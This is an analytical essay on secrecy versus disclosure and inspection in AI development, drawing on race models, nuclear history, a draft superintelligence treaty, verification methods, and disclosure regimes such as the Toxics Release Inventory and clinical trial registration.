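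These distinctions help explain Szilard's mixed results. According to *Nuclear Fission* (1986), it was already common knowledge in 1939 that fission had brought an immensely destructive bomb closer. Nobody could therefore have suppressed the idea, but Szilard and his colleagues could still withhold data, such as the carbon figure. The later dispute over bird flu research was also mainly about data, since everyone knew the experiments had worked. Morland's article was more of an attention hazard, because he picked out the important facts from a large public literature.

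Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts to suppress information often backfire, because an adversary who notices them may conclude that the information is valuable. In 1942, for example, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western physicists had stopped publishing on fission, and he wrote to Stalin to urge work on a bomb. Redactions in AI safety reports could reveal similar clues on a smaller scale, especially where developers are legally required to describe what they removed.

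Secrecy also cannot always protect a country from the results of its own research. Bostrom imagines a leading country that can keep only its newest generation of weapons secret. If it develops new generations faster, its rivals advance faster too, so its lead stays the same while everyone's weapons become more destructive. Such a country would do better to slow down than to tighten security. The argument probably applies to AI, since the AI Futures Project expects some algorithms to leak even under its strictest security design.

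Bostrom catalogued harms but did not weigh them against the benefits of publication. Someone who calls information hazardous therefore gives a reason to consider withholding it, but must still show that withholding it would do more good than harm.

### Which kinds of openness could make AI more dangerous

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom attempts some of that weighing. He treats openness about source code, science, capabilities, safety techniques and goals as separate choices, because a developer can be open about some and secretive about others.

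Publishing source code and scientific findings lets more people use the best methods cheaply, and Bostrom expects this to do more good than harm in the short run. He worries about the period around the arrival of very advanced AI. Openness narrows the gap between the leading developer and the others, as Bostrom (2017) also observed in conference slides. A leader with a two-year advantage can spend six months on safety and still win, but a leader with only a one-month advantage cannot, and it may give up any precaution that would slow it down or reduce performance. Bostrom thinks openness about capabilities could have the same effect, but he is less certain of this.

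He is more favorable to openness about safety measures and goals. Shared safety techniques can help every developer avoid accidents, and outsiders who know a developer's goals can object to them. He thinks both kinds of openness are plausibly good, whether one cares most about people alive today or equally about future generations. His view of openness about code and science may depend on that choice, presumably because people alive today have more to gain from getting AI early.

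Secrecy about research also has drawbacks. Strong researchers want to publish because it builds their reputations, so a secretive employer will find it harder to hire them. Szilard noticed the same problem in 1939 and suggested a fund to compensate young physicists who agreed not to publish. Openness may also make it less likely that a small group will keep the benefits of AI to itself. Bostrom favors partial openness, in which outsiders can contribute to a project's safety work and supervise its plans. This supports withholding methods, and possibly capabilities, from competitors, but it doesn't support a company hiding how it manages risk.

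### How knowing a rival's strength can raise the danger

Capabilities are the hardest case, because regulators and the public want to know what a model can do, and so do competitors. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, used a mathematical model to ask what happens when teams in a race learn how strong they and their rivals are. The race works like this:

1. Each team has a capability, *c*, which chance sets anywhere between 0 and a maximum, *µ*.
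2. Each team chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI.
4. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' safety levels make no difference.
5. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. The number *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

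Each team picks the safety level that serves it best, given how the others will behave. Suppose there are two teams, with *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2.

If neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own, both choose complete safety, and the risk of disaster is zero. By cutting its safety level by 0.1, a team would raise its chance of winning by about 5 percentage points, but it would also add a 10% risk of disaster to the half of cases in which it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss cancel out, so the team has no reason to reduce safety.

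If each team knows only its own capability, it sets its safety level at half that capability. A strong team takes more care than a weak one because it is more likely to win and so has more to lose. The average risk of disaster is one in three.

If both teams know both capabilities, the stronger team sets its safety level equal to its lead, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2, it sets its safety level at only 0.2, because at any higher level the weaker team could overtake it by taking almost no precautions. The average risk rises to 5/12, or about 42%.

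The average combines close races, where secrecy lowers the risk, with lopsided ones, where secrecy raises it. If the teams' capabilities are 1.6 and 1.4, the risk is 20% when each team knows only its own capability and 80% when each also knows the other's. But if they are 1.6 and 0.4, publishing them cuts the risk from 20% to zero, because the leader learns that it has time to be careful.

The result also depends on how many teams there are and how they feel about one another. Putting other values into the formulas gives these risks:

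| Setting | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, *µ* = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

With five teams, the advantage of secrecy almost disappears. In the last row, where the teams are less hostile and skipping precautions matters more than skill, openness is safer than private knowledge.

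Policymakers cannot produce the safest case, in which teams don't know their own abilities. They can only choose whether that knowledge is private or public, and in the original two-team example that choice changes the risk by about eight percentage points. The model also has no regulators and no outsiders who find mistakes, so it leaves out everything that supporters of disclosure hope to gain. If public scrutiny prevented one disaster in five, and the teams did not respond by taking more risks, the 42% risk under disclosure would fall to 33% and secrecy would have no advantage.

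### What luck changes

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the team with the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) instead models two competing states, where the one with the lower score can still win by luck. A number *m*, called decisiveness, determines how much luck matters. A state that leads by 0.2 wins 55% of the time when *m* is 1, 77% when *m* is 6 and 98% when *m* is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches that of Armstrong and colleagues.

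They found that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness and enmity are both high. In a simulation with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge became more dangerous once decisiveness (*m*) rose above about 6. Below that level, luck matters more, so a close follower gains little by skipping precautions and the leader has less need to skip them too. Luck makes races much safer when capabilities are public, because the main danger then comes from close races. When capabilities are private, most of the danger comes from weak states that gamble, and luck does less to discourage them.

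Luck therefore accounts for most of the disagreement between the two papers. Both find that teams are safest when nobody knows any team's capability. Both also treat capability as fixed, so neither includes Bostrom's concern that published methods would help a follower catch up. In the earlier model with *e* = 1, a publication that cut the leader's advantage from 0.6 to 0.3 would raise the risk of disaster in an open race from 40% to 70%. So publishing methods could be dangerous even where publishing test scores is harmless.

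Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the case for secrecy with South Africa, which built six nuclear weapons in secret without provoking its rivals into a race. They illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were producing missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds by 1959, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961, when American officials learned the truth, the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Credible disclosure of the Soviet programme might have prevented the rush. Both cases were chosen to illustrate the paper's theory, so they are not evidence that it is correct.

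They suggest that openness is best early in a technology's development, when progress is uncertain, and that secrecy becomes safer near the end. They use this to explain why fission research was published openly before 1940. According to Weart, however, Joliot published partly because he feared a competitor would do so first. Competition for credit leads scientists to publish quickly, but companies and armies competing for an advantage have reason to hide what they find.

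The advice is hard to apply to AI because nobody can measure decisiveness directly. In 2023 Emery-Xu and colleagues described talk of imminent transformative AI as hype that might needlessly encourage racing. Progress since then has made that judgement look dated. If developers can now improve AI systems fairly predictably by using more computing power, the AI race has become more decisive, and their model would support secrecy about capabilities more strongly.

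Two newer studies complicate the case for secrecy. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development, and falling behind drove players toward unsafe choices. If companies behave like these players, learning that it is far behind may not make a company more careful, although the mathematical models predict that it would. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh examined two firms deciding how fast to advance while sharing the risk of disaster. They found that hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a slower pace. Armstrong and colleagues had already conceded that secrecy can damage the trust that an agreement needs. Secrecy is therefore most useful if the race will continue regardless, and it is a poor choice for anyone who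 hopes to slow the race by agreement.

### A Manhattan Project for AI

Some advocates of secrecy want the government to take over AI development. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most intellectual work. A single government project could keep methods from China more effectively than several competing companies, and it would reduce the number of American teams racing to build the technology.

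AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) examines what it would take to protect an AGI's weights from theft. The project would have to keep the weights in guarded buildings with no connection to outside networks and check every component for hidden flaws. If China were determined to steal the model, the project would need the highest security level in a RAND report, which is meant to stop organizations with 1,000 or more spies, hackers and engineers. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND report, said that only the small groups working directly with the weights would have to follow the strictest rules.

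Staffing would still be difficult. The original Manhattan Project employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, and the FBI investigated all of them. By some measures, nearly half of the best AI researchers come from China, and many might not pass a background check. Others could take jobs at companies with fewer restrictions. Using the model outside the guarded buildings would create another way for its capabilities to leak, because a competitor could train a smaller model to imitate its answers.

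The Manhattan Project also kept its secrets less well than its reputation suggests. It hid its work from most of Congress and the American public, but Soviet spies passed much of it to the country that became the United States' main rival after the war. Their spying probably brought the Soviet bomb forward by a year or two, according to work that Emery-Xu and colleagues cite.

There is good evidence that classified use of AI is growing, but that is different from a secret project to build it. In May 2026 *The New York Times* reported that the White House had approved a secret $9 billion request for AI chips and supporting infrastructure. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026) reprints the article, which relies on current and former officials. Congress still had to approve the money, but the administration was redirecting another $800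 million to get computing capacity sooner. Intelligence agencies lacked the newest chips on their classified networks, so they could not test or use the latest versions of ChatGPT there.

The agencies wanted the chips to run commercial models. The report contains no evidence that they were training a frontier model of their own. It describes a classified contract under negotiation between Anthropic and the National Security Agency, which was already using one of the company's advanced models. Officials said the contract would bar the agency from using the model on Americans' data. A White House spokesman refused to discuss the shortage and complained about leaks to reporters.

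### Who can check a classified programme

The public cannot check whether an intelligence agency obeys a classified contract, and it learns little from budgets. The Federation of American Scientists lists a series of official releases that each gave a single total for a year's intelligence or military intelligence spending. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI race encourages secrecy, which makes serious public debate about the risks harder.

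Oversight of secret programmes falls mainly to the intelligence committees in Congress and to agencies' inspectors general, who investigate wrongdoing. Scientists within a programme can also raise concerns. During the Manhattan Project, Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and his colleagues calculated that this was very unlikely. That was a serious internal check, but nobody outside the project could review the calculations or object to the remaining risk.

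The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments provided the fullest evidence of what such arrangements can miss. President Clinton created the committee in January 1994 and ordered federal agencies to search their records on its behalf. Its final report, in October 1995, identified nearly 4,000 experiments that the government had sponsored between 1944 and 1974. Most of them probably involved doses too small to injure anyone.

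In the best-known case, doctors injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium between 1945 and 1947 to learn how quickly the body gets rid of it. The government needed the answer to set safety limits for workers who built bombs. The doctors apparently told almost none of the patients what they were receiving. During the war this silence had a military reason, since even the word "plutonium" was classified. But in 1947 an official at the Atomic Energy Commission, which had taken over the bomb programme, told staff to keep documents on human experiments secret if they might harm public opinion or lead to lawsuits. The committee concluded that officials had sometimes used secrecy to avoid embarrassment and legal liability when national security did not require it.

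Secrecy also weakened the government's rules. In 1953 the secretary of defense required written consent from the subjects of certain military experiments, but his memorandum was top secret, and many researchers who should have followed it may never have seen it. People who lived near secret sites could not protect themselves. In December 1949 staff at the Hanford plutonium works in Washington state deliberately released radioactive iodine into the air, probably to test methods of detecting Soviet plutonium production. Local residents did not find out until 1986.

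The committee found that doctors doing unclassified research at the time also often failed to obtain consent, so secrecy was not the only cause of the abuses. But it did stop patients and their families from complaining or suing. Officials with security clearance had known about the plutonium injections for decades. A congressional subcommittee described them in a 1986 report that attracted little attention. The full inquiry followed only after the journalist Eileen Welsome identified several of the patients in 1993, by which time nearly all of those injected had died.

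A defender of secrecy can fairly reply that the committee did not need to publish the design of a bomb to expose the experiments. This suggests that a government can protect dangerous technical details and still let outsiders examine how a programme treats people. In 1997 Clinton ordered agencies to include at least one member from outside the government, with security clearance where necessary, on every panel that reviews classified human research. His order covered experiments on human subjects, so it would not apply to a classified AI programme without human subjects, even if an accident there could harm millions of people.

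## The case for inspection rather than disclosure

People who put inspection first argue that a disclosure duty binds mainly honest developers, because a developer that cheats reveals nothing about its risks. Review by outsiders with security clearances has a similar weakness, since they can review only the programmes that officials bring to them. Supporters of inspection therefore want inspectors who can enter sites, control over the materials that a dangerous project needs, and penalties heavy enough to deter cheating. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, also states that self-reporting by AI developers does not replace outside verification.

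### When hiding pays

A simple calculation shows how inspectors, materials and penalties fit together. Suppose a project's leaders are deciding whether to hide it illegally from an authority. They gain *G* if the project stays hidden and pay a penalty *F* if the authority catches them. Concealment costs them *C* either way. If *p* is the chance of getting caught, hiding pays when:

(1 − *p*)*G* − *pF* − *C* > 0

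Hiding is therefore no longer worthwhile once *p* reaches (*G* − *C*) / (*G* + *F*). With *G* = 100, *F* = 400 and *C* = 10, the threshold is 90/500, or 18%.

Inspectors raise *p* and penalties raise *F*. Control of materials raises *C*, because a project that can't buy chips or uranium openly has to smuggle them. A disclosure duty can counteract all three by raising *G*, the gain from hiding a project instead of declaring it, because declared projects have to reveal more. If a heavier duty, such as a requirement to publish methods, doubled *G* to 200, hiding would remain worthwhile until the chance of detection reached about 32%.

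These numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real project. Changing them shows what matters most:

| Situation | *G* | *F* | *C* | Hiding stops paying at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 100 | 400 | 10 | 18% |
| Heavier disclosure duty | 200 | 400 | 10 | 32% |
| Heavier duty and double the penalty | 200 | 800 | 10 | 19% |
| Materials much harder to obtain | 100 | 400 | 50 | 10% |
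| Token fine | 100 | 1 | 10 | 89% |
| Enormous prize | 10,000 | 400 | 10 | 96% |

Doubling the penalty almost cancels the effect of the heavier duty, so disclosure need not drive projects into hiding if enforcement is strengthened to match. The token fine is like a $1 million penalty for keeping a secret worth $100 million. The last row is the most worrying, because a government that expects superintelligence to decide its future might not be deterred by any realistic chance of detection. Inspectors would then have to stop the project physically.

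The calculation assumes that a project loses everything it gained when it is caught, but a company might keep the algorithms it discovered. If it kept the full gain, the 18% would rise to 22.5%. The calculation also leaves out timing, and catching a dangerous project after it has finished may be no use. The project's leaders may misjudge *p*, or care less about the penalty than their employer does. A disclosure duty can also raise *p* by giving inspectors better information. The calculation applies only to undeclared projects, since lawful undisclosed ones face no penalty.

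### A draft treaty on superintelligence

The most detailed draft treaty of this kind is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that believes superintelligence could cause human extinction. The treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, under a council with only the United States and China as initial members. Scher and colleagues reject voluntary declaration of AI chips because some owners would refuse and each government would assume that the other was hiding chips.

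The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Anyone planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would have to report it beforehand and let officials examine all the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the facility would both have to approve the run in writing, after checking that it used only techniques on an approved list. Cameras, power meters and network monitors would then help inspectors see what the chips were doing. Inspectors could rerun some of the declared work to check that the results matched. If they still couldn't tell whether a data centre was breaking the rules, its chips would have to be switched off.

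To rule out undeclared work, the treaty would require governments to put every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips into a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They could perform 10²² operations in about a week but would need two years to reach the banned level. Governments would register all larger clusters within 120 days, update the register every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving chips.

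Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. This is practical because one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) expects tracking chips to work better than searching for secret data centres, partly because developers are learning to spread one training run across many sites.

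Chip tracking will not reveal better algorithms. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that once took 10²⁴ operations to train would take about 1.2 × 10²² after four years, and 16 chips could train it in nine days. The treaty would therefore also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or reduces the computing needed to train it. Total research transparency would make most of that research public.

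Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff. Under their proposal, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors inside high-risk organizations. Whistleblowers and their families could claim asylum in other member countries. These measures would be a heavy burden on people who have done nothing wrong. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse such powers, but they think the concentration of power that superintelligence might bring is a greater danger.

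A government with credible information about a suspicious site could request a challenge inspection. If the council agreed by consensus, the host country would have to grant access within 24 hours, and officials could search people and vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. The consensus requirement means the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory. Either could also block a finding that it had broken the treaty. Each government would still have its own intelligence agencies and would receive everything the treaty's technical staff learned.

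Penalties start with closer monitoring, confiscation of chips and sanctions. As a last resort, any member could sabotage or bomb a project that was violating the treaty, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. A nuclear-armed country seems unlikely to keep this promise after an attack on its own data centres. The threat is more credible against smaller countries, which are also less likely to build superintelligence first. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty and propose building up to it in stages.

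### Six ways to check AI work

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, ask how governments could check compliance with such agreements, but leave open what the rules should be. They consider projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. Inspectors have to establish that a declared model was trained as its developer claims and that its test results are genuine. To rule out undeclared work, they also have to account for all the computing in known data centres and show that there are no hidden ones.

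Each of six "layers" could eventually provide evidence on all these points:

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep records of their own activity for confidential analysis | A supplier might tamper with the chips, and insecure ones may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
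| Physical sensors | Power meters help estimate total computing, and trusted chips rerun samples of the declared work | Requires separate computers that both sides trust |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations confidentially | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies in what employees tell them | Employees may lie successfully |
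| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, hacking and intercepted communications | Other countries can't easily check the evidence |

Accounting for computing works much like a financial audit. A data centre with 10,000 H100 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If inspectors confirm what the chips did for 7 million of them, 200,000 are unexplained. On the assumptions in the MIRI draft, a banned training run needs about 280,000 chip-hours, so one month's gap is too small for a run. But if the same gap appeared the next month, the owner could have completed a banned run in the unexplained time. An accounting error of just under 3% is therefore too large for a data centre of this size.

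Several layers make detection more likely. If two independent layers each had a 10% chance of exposing a hidden project, their combined chance would be 19%, just enough to make hiding not worthwhile in the starting case above. Four such layers would have a 34% chance, which would be enough even with the heavier disclosure duty. However, the layers may fail together. A government that staffed a secret project only with loyal officers and kept them under surveillance would weaken both the whistleblower programme and the interviews.

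Baker and colleagues think governments would need little preparation to use the three layers that rely on people. They expect determined states could get around the technical layers until researchers solve a long list of problems. An inspectorate created today would therefore depend most on the layers that rely on people, whose effectiveness is hardest to predict.

### How inspection can expose a country to attack

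A government would not admit inspectors, even with perfect instruments, if it feared what else they would learn. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this fear is the main obstacle to arms control. An agreement needs enough monitoring to reveal cheating, but the same monitoring may show a rival where to attack, a problem they call the transparency–security trade-off.

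They model one state that might arm in secret and another that monitors it. Leaving out the discount they apply to future benefits, the first state will keep an agreement if:

[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *λW* − *k*

Here *λ* is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, and *τ* is the chance that monitoring detects the attempt. *W* is how much the state gains by arming successfully instead of being caught, and *k* is the cost of trying. *S* is the most the agreement can offer the state for complying. The state loses that reward if the monitors catch it or if it succeeds, because its new weapons then become known.

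Suppose *S* = 20, *W* = 100 and *k* = 1. If secret arming has a 10% chance of success in each period, monitoring must have at least a 39% chance of detecting it. If the chance of success is 20%, the required chance of detection rises to 94%. These numbers are also illustrative, but unlike the simpler calculation, they account for the speed of the project. Faster progress in AI would require much closer monitoring.

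Coe and Vaynman then add a limit on monitoring. If the monitoring state learns too much from inspections, it will do better by attacking or building up its own forces than by keeping the agreement. The other state foresees this and refuses inspections that intrusive. When the monitoring needed to catch cheating exceeds what is safe to accept, no agreement is possible. They show that without this limit, some level of monitoring would always make an agreement worthwhile, however tempting it was to cheat.

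Iraq is a good test of why states resist inspection. After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors searched the country for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons work. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. If it had resisted only to protect illegal weapons, it should then have become more cooperative, but it kept obstructing inspectors.

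Saddam Hussein also had reason to fear inspections because the United States was trying to help his domestic opponents overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. His palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work, but inspectors who searched them could also learn how his guards protected him. Almost all the obstructed visits involved sites of this kind. The Special Security Office was responsible for both hiding the weapons programmes and protecting Saddam. In captured recordings, he and his officials discuss whether granting an inspection request would endanger the regime.

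American officials mostly took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq still had something to hide, and in 2003 the United States invaded. The recordings and the pattern of obstruction are strong evidence that the trade-off influenced Iraq's behaviour. Coe and Vaynman also claim that without the trade-off, the United States could have been satisfied that Iraq was complying and there would have been no war. That is much less certain, since the United States also wanted to remove Saddam. Coe and Vaynman's evidence that enough inspectors could have determined whether Iraq was complying comes partly from the search after the invasion, when Iraq's government could no longer refuse access.

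Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat lack of cooperation as a sign of cheating, as nuclear agreements do. This rule discourages obstruction, but in Iraq a similar inference led to the wrong conclusion.

AI inspections would create the same difficulty wherever a data centre holds other secrets. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that even its location or computing capacity could reveal militarily useful information. Under the MIRI draft, sensitive sites, such as those belonging to armies and intelligence agencies, could have less physical access for foreign inspectors and more automated monitoring. This makes inspections easier for governments to accept, but it also gives a government that wants to cheat an obvious place to hide a project. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) describe a further dilemma in *Dual Use Deception*. Governments want to limit a technology's military uses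 without losing valuable civilian ones, and the same AI chips can serve both.

### Checks that protect secrets

The proposed answer is a check that reveals only whether a project obeys the rules. American and Soviet negotiators found one in the 1980s while working on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned a class of land-based missiles. The United States first proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections, then realized it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors in its own most sensitive factories. It later suggested a sensor for a Soviet missile factory that could show whether a missile leaving the plant was a banned type, without revealing the design of permitted ones.

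The talks succeeded partly because of technology, but also because Soviet leaders had decided that their generals were resisting inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. According to New Books Network, Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* argues that domestic political change, such as a new leader, can create uncertainty that makes arms control possible.

For AI, the closest equivalent is confidential computing, a security feature in recent chips. A developer supplies a model, an inspector supplies a test, and both agree on the program that will run them. The chip hides each party's input from the other and releases only the result. This could let a government prove that a model had passed a test without handing over the weights. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says that some forms of verification can already use confidential computing, but that it probably wouldn't resist every attack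 a state could mount.

Another method limits what chips can do without examining the work they are doing. Training requires chips to exchange far more data than answering users does. Inspectors could allow fast connections within a group of, say, 128 chips but only slow ones to the outside. The group could still answer questions in text but would be of little use in a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think this needs only minor changes to existing technology and no access to anyone's code, though inspectors would need to examine the cables.

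More ambitious designs put a secure processor beside each AI chip. The processor could compare the chip's memory with the declared work, and its case could destroy the chip if someone tampered with it. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. Rival governments could also jointly build and guard a neutral data centre and run sensitive checks there.

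Most of these methods are immature. Scher and Thiergart found that the vast majority of the verification methods they studied needed years of research before they could be used. Experts consulted for the UN brief disagreed about whether checks built into hardware would ever work between rival states. The most optimistic expected them to be produced at scale within two years for tens of millions of dollars, and the most pessimistic thought this was impossible. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues cited a 2024 estimate that secure monitoring features in chips would take two to five years, and they knew of no significant progress since that estimate.

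Scher and Thiergart point out that physical inspections can often substitute for the missing technology. But inspectors walking through a data centre are also the most likely to see other secrets. Governments would have to accept this more intrusive form of inspection until the technology matures.

A trusted third party could also inspect sites and report only whether a country was complying. Coe and Vaynman note that both sides would have to believe that the inspectors were impartial and that no spy could infiltrate them. The CIA's activities in Iraq give governments good reason to doubt that spies could be kept out.

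### Why inspectors may still need public information

Supporters of disclosure can reply that there are few inspectors and they have to know where to look. The MIRI draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. Suppose a country has 1,000 buildings that could contain a hidden project, and that inspecting the right one always exposes it. Twenty random inspections would have a 2% chance of finding the project. If planning records, electricity data and news reports narrowed the list to 100 buildings, the chance would rise to 20%, just above the 18% at which hiding stopped being worthwhile in the starting case.

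But if the disclosure rules also doubled the value of hiding, inspectors would have to narrow the list to about 63 buildings. The rules' effect depends on what they make public. Disclosing a data centre's location and power supply helps inspectors find it and usually does its owner little harm. Publishing algorithms harms the owner much more and does little to help inspectors find a building. A government that wanted disclosure to support inspection would therefore start with facilities, chip purchases and electricity use.

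Public information has made inspectors unnecessary before. In the 1920s and 1930s, the major powers agreed to limit large warships without any right to inspect shipyards. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and governments could rely on spies and press reports to reveal any substantial cheating. The same governments failed to limit aircraft, partly because a factory could switch quickly from civilian planes to bombers. The largest AI data centres are more like battleships, since they are hard to hide and the press already reports on many of them, while a small cluster running a new algorithm is more like the aircraft factory.

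Publicity also reveals more about some countries than others. Coe and Vaynman expect agreements to be easier between open societies, because a free press already reports much of what inspectors would otherwise have to discover, and inspections put fewer secrets at risk. During the Cold War, the United States believed that its openness put it at a disadvantage, so it pressed for inspections, which the Soviet Union resisted. An AI agreement between the United States and China would probably face a similar imbalance, because China could learn much more from the American press than the United States could from the Chinese press.

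## Whether disclosure duties are obeyed and change conduct

Inspectors can use public information only if projects supply it accurately. The AI laws are too new to provide much evidence of whether they will, but American factories have reported their toxic pollution since the late 1980s, and a 2007 law requires many drug trials to publish their results. Reported pollution fell a lot, although actual pollution fell by less. Most trials missed their deadline for publishing results, and the regulator has never fined anyone for it.

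### The Toxics Release Inventory

In December 1984 poisonous gas escaped from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people nearby. Union Carbide, an American company, controlled the plant's owner, and Americans began asking what the plants in their own towns might release. In 1986 Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory, a public database that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs.

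A factory must report to the inventory if it has at least ten full-time employees and handles enough of a listed chemical. The usual threshold is 25,000 pounds a year for a chemical it makes or processes and 10,000 pounds for one it uses in other ways. For each chemical, the factory reports the pounds it released into the air, water and land, and the pounds it sent elsewhere for treatment or disposal. Every factory fills in the same form, so anyone can rank them. The inventory sets no limit on how much a factory can release.

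People living near a plant often knew that it polluted, but not how much. Moulton, Sanders and Wentland quote an environmental campaigner on this point in their study of the heavily polluting industries that joined the inventory in 1998. Investors hadn't known the amounts either. In *Pollution as News*, Hamilton (1995) examined how share prices moved when the first figures came out in 1989. He used an event study, which compares a share's return on a given day with the return predicted from the wider market's movement. If a share that normally tracks the market stays flat on a day when the market rises 1%, its abnormal return is −1%.

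Companies in the inventory had statistically significant negative abnormal returns. *Pollution as News* reports that they lost an average of $4.1 million in stock value on the day the data were released. Journalists were also more likely to write about companies with higher pollution figures.

A fall in a company's share price doesn't show that the company polluted less, but Konar and Cohen found in 1997 that companies with large falls later cut their emissions. Those companies may also have had the most waste to cut, and other evidence on market reactions is mixed. *The informational value of Toxics Release Inventory performance* found that investors punished chemical companies for increases without rewarding decreases, while they rewarded electric utilities for decreases without punishing increases. In the forest products industry, researchers found no significant reaction.

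Reported releases of the chemicals that stayed on the list fell by about 45% between 1988 and the late 1990s. Many people credit disclosure, but Bui points out in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* that the earlier research consisted mainly of stock-market studies. Regulators also tightened ordinary pollution limits in the same years, and equipment installed to meet one limit can reduce other releases too.

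Some of the fall came from changes in reporting. The law lets plants estimate their releases instead of measuring them. If a plant switches from a formula that assumes 2% of a solvent evaporates to one that assumes 1%, its reported releases halve even though its actual releases stay the same. In 2006 Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton compared companies' reports with readings from government air monitors. The monitors did not always show the large falls that companies had reported, and the reports on lead and nitric acid, two heavily regulated chemicals, looked inaccurate. The inventory probably did reduce pollution, but by less than 45%.

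### Public access to chemical-accident scenarios

The inventory mainly covers routine releases, whereas Bhopal was an accident. In 1990 Congress therefore required plants with large stocks of dangerous chemicals to write risk management plans. Each plan includes a worst-case scenario, which estimates how far a toxic cloud could travel if the largest container failed and how many people live within that distance. Roughly 15,000 plants had to file one.

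Security officials objected to putting the scenarios online, because together they would form a list of targets that anyone could sort by likely casualties. Congress restricted access to them in 1999. Rules from 2000 let the public read the scenarios for up to ten plants a month in government reading rooms, and take notes but not copies. After 11 September 2001, the EPA also took the rest of the plans off its website, including plants' accident histories.

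The reading rooms were a sensible compromise. A resident could still look up the plant down the road, but one person reading ten scenarios a month would need 125 years to get through all 15,000 and find the deadliest. This reduces what Bostrom calls an attention hazard. The removals of 2001 are harder to defend, because a plant's accident history is much more useful to people who live nearby than to a terrorist. Both kinds of restriction also have a drawback, because few people will travel to a reading room, and the pressure that Hamilton measured depended on journalists and investors seeing the figures.

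### Why trials have to register

About one in 20 trials of a useless drug will show an effect by chance, under the usual 5% standard of statistical significance. A company that ran 20 such trials and published only the most flattering one would badly mislead doctors. SmithKline Beecham did worse when it concealed results showing that its antidepressant paroxetine did not help adolescents and increased their suicidal thoughts and behaviour, as The Good Men Project's *In a Long-Awaited Move, FDA Enforces Trial Result Transparency* recounts.

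Registration makes such gaps visible. US law requires the sponsor, the organization responsible for a trial, to register most drug and device trials beyond the earliest stage on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov, within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. Leading medical journals expect registration before enrollment begins. The sponsor's entry describes what the trial will measure and when it should finish, and is written before anyone knows the outcome. If the results never appear, the entry remains public and anyone can ask what happened. The entry also provides evidence if the sponsor switches to a more favorable measure after seeing the data.

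The 2007 law gave sponsors a year to post results after collecting the last data on a trial's main outcome. For a decade, people disagreed about which trials it covered. Rules that took effect in 2017 tied coverage to specific entries in the registry, so outsiders could then work out which trials were overdue.

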